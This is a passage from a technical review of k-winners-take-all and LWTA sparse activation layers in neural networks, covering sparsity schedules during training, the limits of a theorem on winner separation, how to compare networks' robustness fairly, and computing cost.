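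In other experiments with sparse layers, keeping more units also often worked better when the rule allowed it. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) compares top-k and LWTA with ReLU and chooses k by accuracy on held-out data, up to a limit of 10% of the layer. The chosen k was at this limit in about half of the classification settings and in 59% to 69% of the regression settings, where the network predicts a number instead of a class.

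### Lowering γ gradually

Xiao and colleagues found that training converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less. Different images activate different subsets of units, and each small subset learns only from the images that activate it. Xiao and colleagues therefore started training with more winners and gradually reduced the number.

To reach γ = 0.1 without adversarial training, the gradual method first trains at γ = 0.2 for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), then lowers γ by 0.005 every two epochs. A layer of 65,536 units starts with 13,107 winners and loses about 328 at each step, so the weights only have to adjust to a small change each time. In the reported tests on ResNet-18 and a wide residual network, this method gave better clean and robust accuracy than training directly at the target γ when that target was below 0.2.

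The schedule takes 20 steps, or 40 epochs, which brings the total for the k-WTA networks at γ = 0.1 to about 90 epochs. The ReLU networks trained for 80, so the extra training might have narrowed the accuracy gap a little.

A fixed step also removes a larger share of the winners as γ falls. Lowering γ by 0.005 removes 2.5% of them when γ is 0.2 and 25% when it is 0.02. If Xiao and colleagues used the same steps throughout their sweep, some of the collapse in accuracy at the lowest values may have occurred because the networks had too little time to adapt. Training a separate network at each γ until its accuracy stopped improving would settle this.

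Gradually lowering γ can't explain why LWTA did so much worse than k-WTA, because the gap was even larger (7.1 points) at γ = 0.2, where Xiao and colleagues didn't use that schedule.

### Theorem 2 and its limits

The jumps that hinder an attacker could also hinder training. If each training step replaced many winners, the loss would jump unpredictably. Xiao and colleagues give a reason why this needn't happen. They prove in their second theorem that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, any two training inputs that point in different directions have, with high probability, no winners in common. Training could then adjust the units for one image without disturbing those for another.

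The proof uses the geometry of very wide layers. If all inputs are scaled to length 1, a unit's response is the length of its weight vector times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the input. When the layer is wide enough, every input has at least k units whose weight vectors are unusually long and point in almost exactly the same direction as the input, so these units win.

Suppose a unit's weight vector has length 10 and points in the direction of image A. Its response to A is 10. If the cosine between images A and B is 0.8, its response to B is 8. In a wide enough layer, at least k other units respond to B with more than 8, so this unit is among the winners for A but not for B.

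Another theorem in the same appendix shows that such a layer can fit any set of training labels. The proof picks one winning unit for each image and sets that unit's outgoing weight to the desired label divided by the unit's response. If the response is 10 and the label is 1, the weight is 0.1. No other image activates that unit, so the weight affects only this image's output. The layer is only memorising the labels, so the theorem doesn't imply that the network will classify a new image correctly.

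The main difficulty is that the theorem fixes the number of winners k while the layer grows, so the sparsity ratio γ shrinks towards zero. Xiao and colleagues' networks fix γ instead. At γ = 0.1, each image uses a tenth of the layer, so at most ten images can have entirely separate winners, however wide the layer is. ResNet-18's first layer has 6,553 winners at this ratio, and giving each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images its own set of that size would take about 328 million units.

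Like Theorem 1, Theorem 2 covers only a single layer with independent random weights, not a trained convolutional network. The proof requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and even a small colour photograph has 3,072 of them.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real activation patterns overlap, and their practical argument is weaker than the theorem. They suggest that one weight update changes the winning activations for only a few images, and that the loss sums over many images, so a jump in one image's loss barely affects the total. Their plot for ResNet-18 supports this, since the training loss changes mostly smoothly with the weights.

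Learning may contribute more than random weights to the separation between inputs. Srivastava and colleagues recorded which LWTA units were active for at least 90% of the images of each digit, then compared the digits in pairs. The sets of active units overlapped much more before training than after. Some overlap remained, and similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more units than 1 and 2 did.

*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* restates a separate result that covers new inputs as well as training data. For a smooth target function of d input values, a random top-k layer of m units followed by a linear readout has a worst-case error of at most a constant times (4k/m)^(1/(d−1)), if k is large enough. Halving this bound at fixed k requires increasing m by a factor of 2^(d−1), which is 1,024 for 11 input values. The paper's experiments use far narrower layers, so they don't test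 the bound either.

### Matching networks before comparing them

A less accurate network can look more robust because it gets only the easy images right. Suppose a test set has 900 easy and 100 hard images. Network A classifies all 1,000 clean images correctly. Under noise it gets 855 easy and 40 hard images right, so it keeps 89.5% of its correct answers. Network B gets only the 900 easy images right when clean and 855 of them under noise, so it keeps 95%. B appears more robust, although both networks handle the easy images equally well and A gets 40 more images right under noise.

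If poor training leaves a network five points behind its baseline on clean data, it will usually score lower under noise too, even if its activation function is harmless. Mahmood and colleagues' k-WTA network also had lower clean accuracy because of poor training.

How much clean accuracy a method appears to lose also depends on the baseline. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models average 17.88 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model, but only 9.48 points less than the median one. Matching the architecture helps, but training details still affect the baseline. An adversarially trained ReLU ResNet-18 scored 83.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images in Xiao and colleagues' tests and 85.23% in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). This 1.7-point difference is nearly as large as the measured loss from k-WTA at γ = 0.2.

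Srivastava and colleagues' LWTA network had an error rate of 1.28% on MNIST images treated as plain lists of pixels, against 1.43% for ReLU, but the ReLU figure came from another paper. LWTA did slightly worse than ReLU in their own experiment on the digits 0 to 4, in which both networks had three layers of 1,000 units, the same starting weights and the same final training loss.

| Comparison | Layer widths | Training | Clean accuracy with selection |
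|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, k-WTA | Same | Same for most networks, about 10 extra epochs at γ = 0.1 | Mostly lower |
| Ahmad and Scheinkman, digits | Different | Settings tuned on held-out data | Lower by 0.2 and 0.7 points |
| Ahmad and Scheinkman, speech | Same | Settings tuned on held-out data | Within 0.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Same 50 epochs | Higher by 1.6 and 2.1 points |
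| Srivastava and colleagues, digits 0 to 4 | Same | Same final training loss | Lower by 0.25 points |

Among the robustness tests, Ahmad and Scheinkman's speech experiment comes closest to fully matching the networks it compares, although they differ in the number of non-zero weights. Cohen and Gilmore matched their fully connected networks more strictly, but they tested a rule that doesn't select winners. They started each pair from the same weights and trained both networks to the same accuracy on held-out images. Because their results depend on when training stops, a comparison at several levels of clean accuracy would be more informative than one at a single level.

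A simple control for k-WTA on CIFAR-10 would be a ReLU network narrowed until its clean accuracy falls to 89.3%, but nobody seems to have published one.

Tuning should be equal as well. A k-WTA network has an extra setting, k, so choosing the best of several values gives it more chances to do well. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* notes this advantage and repeats its comparison at fixed levels of sparsity. With 10% of the units kept, the sparse networks still matched ReLU at every layer width tested.

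### Computing cost

An algorithm can find the k largest values without sorting the whole list. It picks a value, splits the list into larger and smaller values, and continues only with the part that contains the k-th largest. If each split halves the list, the work for a list of N values is N + N/2 + N/4 and so on, which stays below 2N. Xiao and colleagues conclude that k-WTA adds no significant overhead, because the work for ReLU also grows in proportion to N. But k-WTA may still be slower, because it has to examine the whole layer before it can pass anything on, while ReLU can process each value independently.

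In principle, skipping multiplications by zero could save far more time than the selection takes. Between the second convolutional layer and the dense layer of Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparse speech network, 12.5% of the inputs and 40% of the weights are non-zero, so only 5% of the products are non-zero, a 20-fold reduction. Ahmad and Scheinkman give a 35-fold reduction for the super-sparse network, but their formula counts the layer width twice. A direct count gives about 53-fold.

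Those figures use the value of k from training. Raising k by 50% after training, as Ahmad and Scheinkman do, increases the active share from 12.5% to 18.75% and lowers the reduction from 20-fold to about 13-fold.

In practice, their sparse networks ran at the same speed as the dense ones, because the software of the time couldn't take advantage of the zeros. The code in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), for example, finds the largest responses in each feature map, builds a mask of ones and zeros, and multiplies the map by it. The output is as large as before, so an ordinary convolution still multiplies every zero by its weights. If 10% of the responses in a 32-by-32 map are kept, the next layer still processes all 1,024 values, of which 922 are zero.

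Skipping those multiplications requires software or hardware that stores only the non-zero values and their positions. Sparse weights are easier to exploit because their zeros stay in the same place after training, whereas the winners change with every input. Rules that set whole feature maps to zero would make skipping simpler, because the hardware could leave out an entire map.
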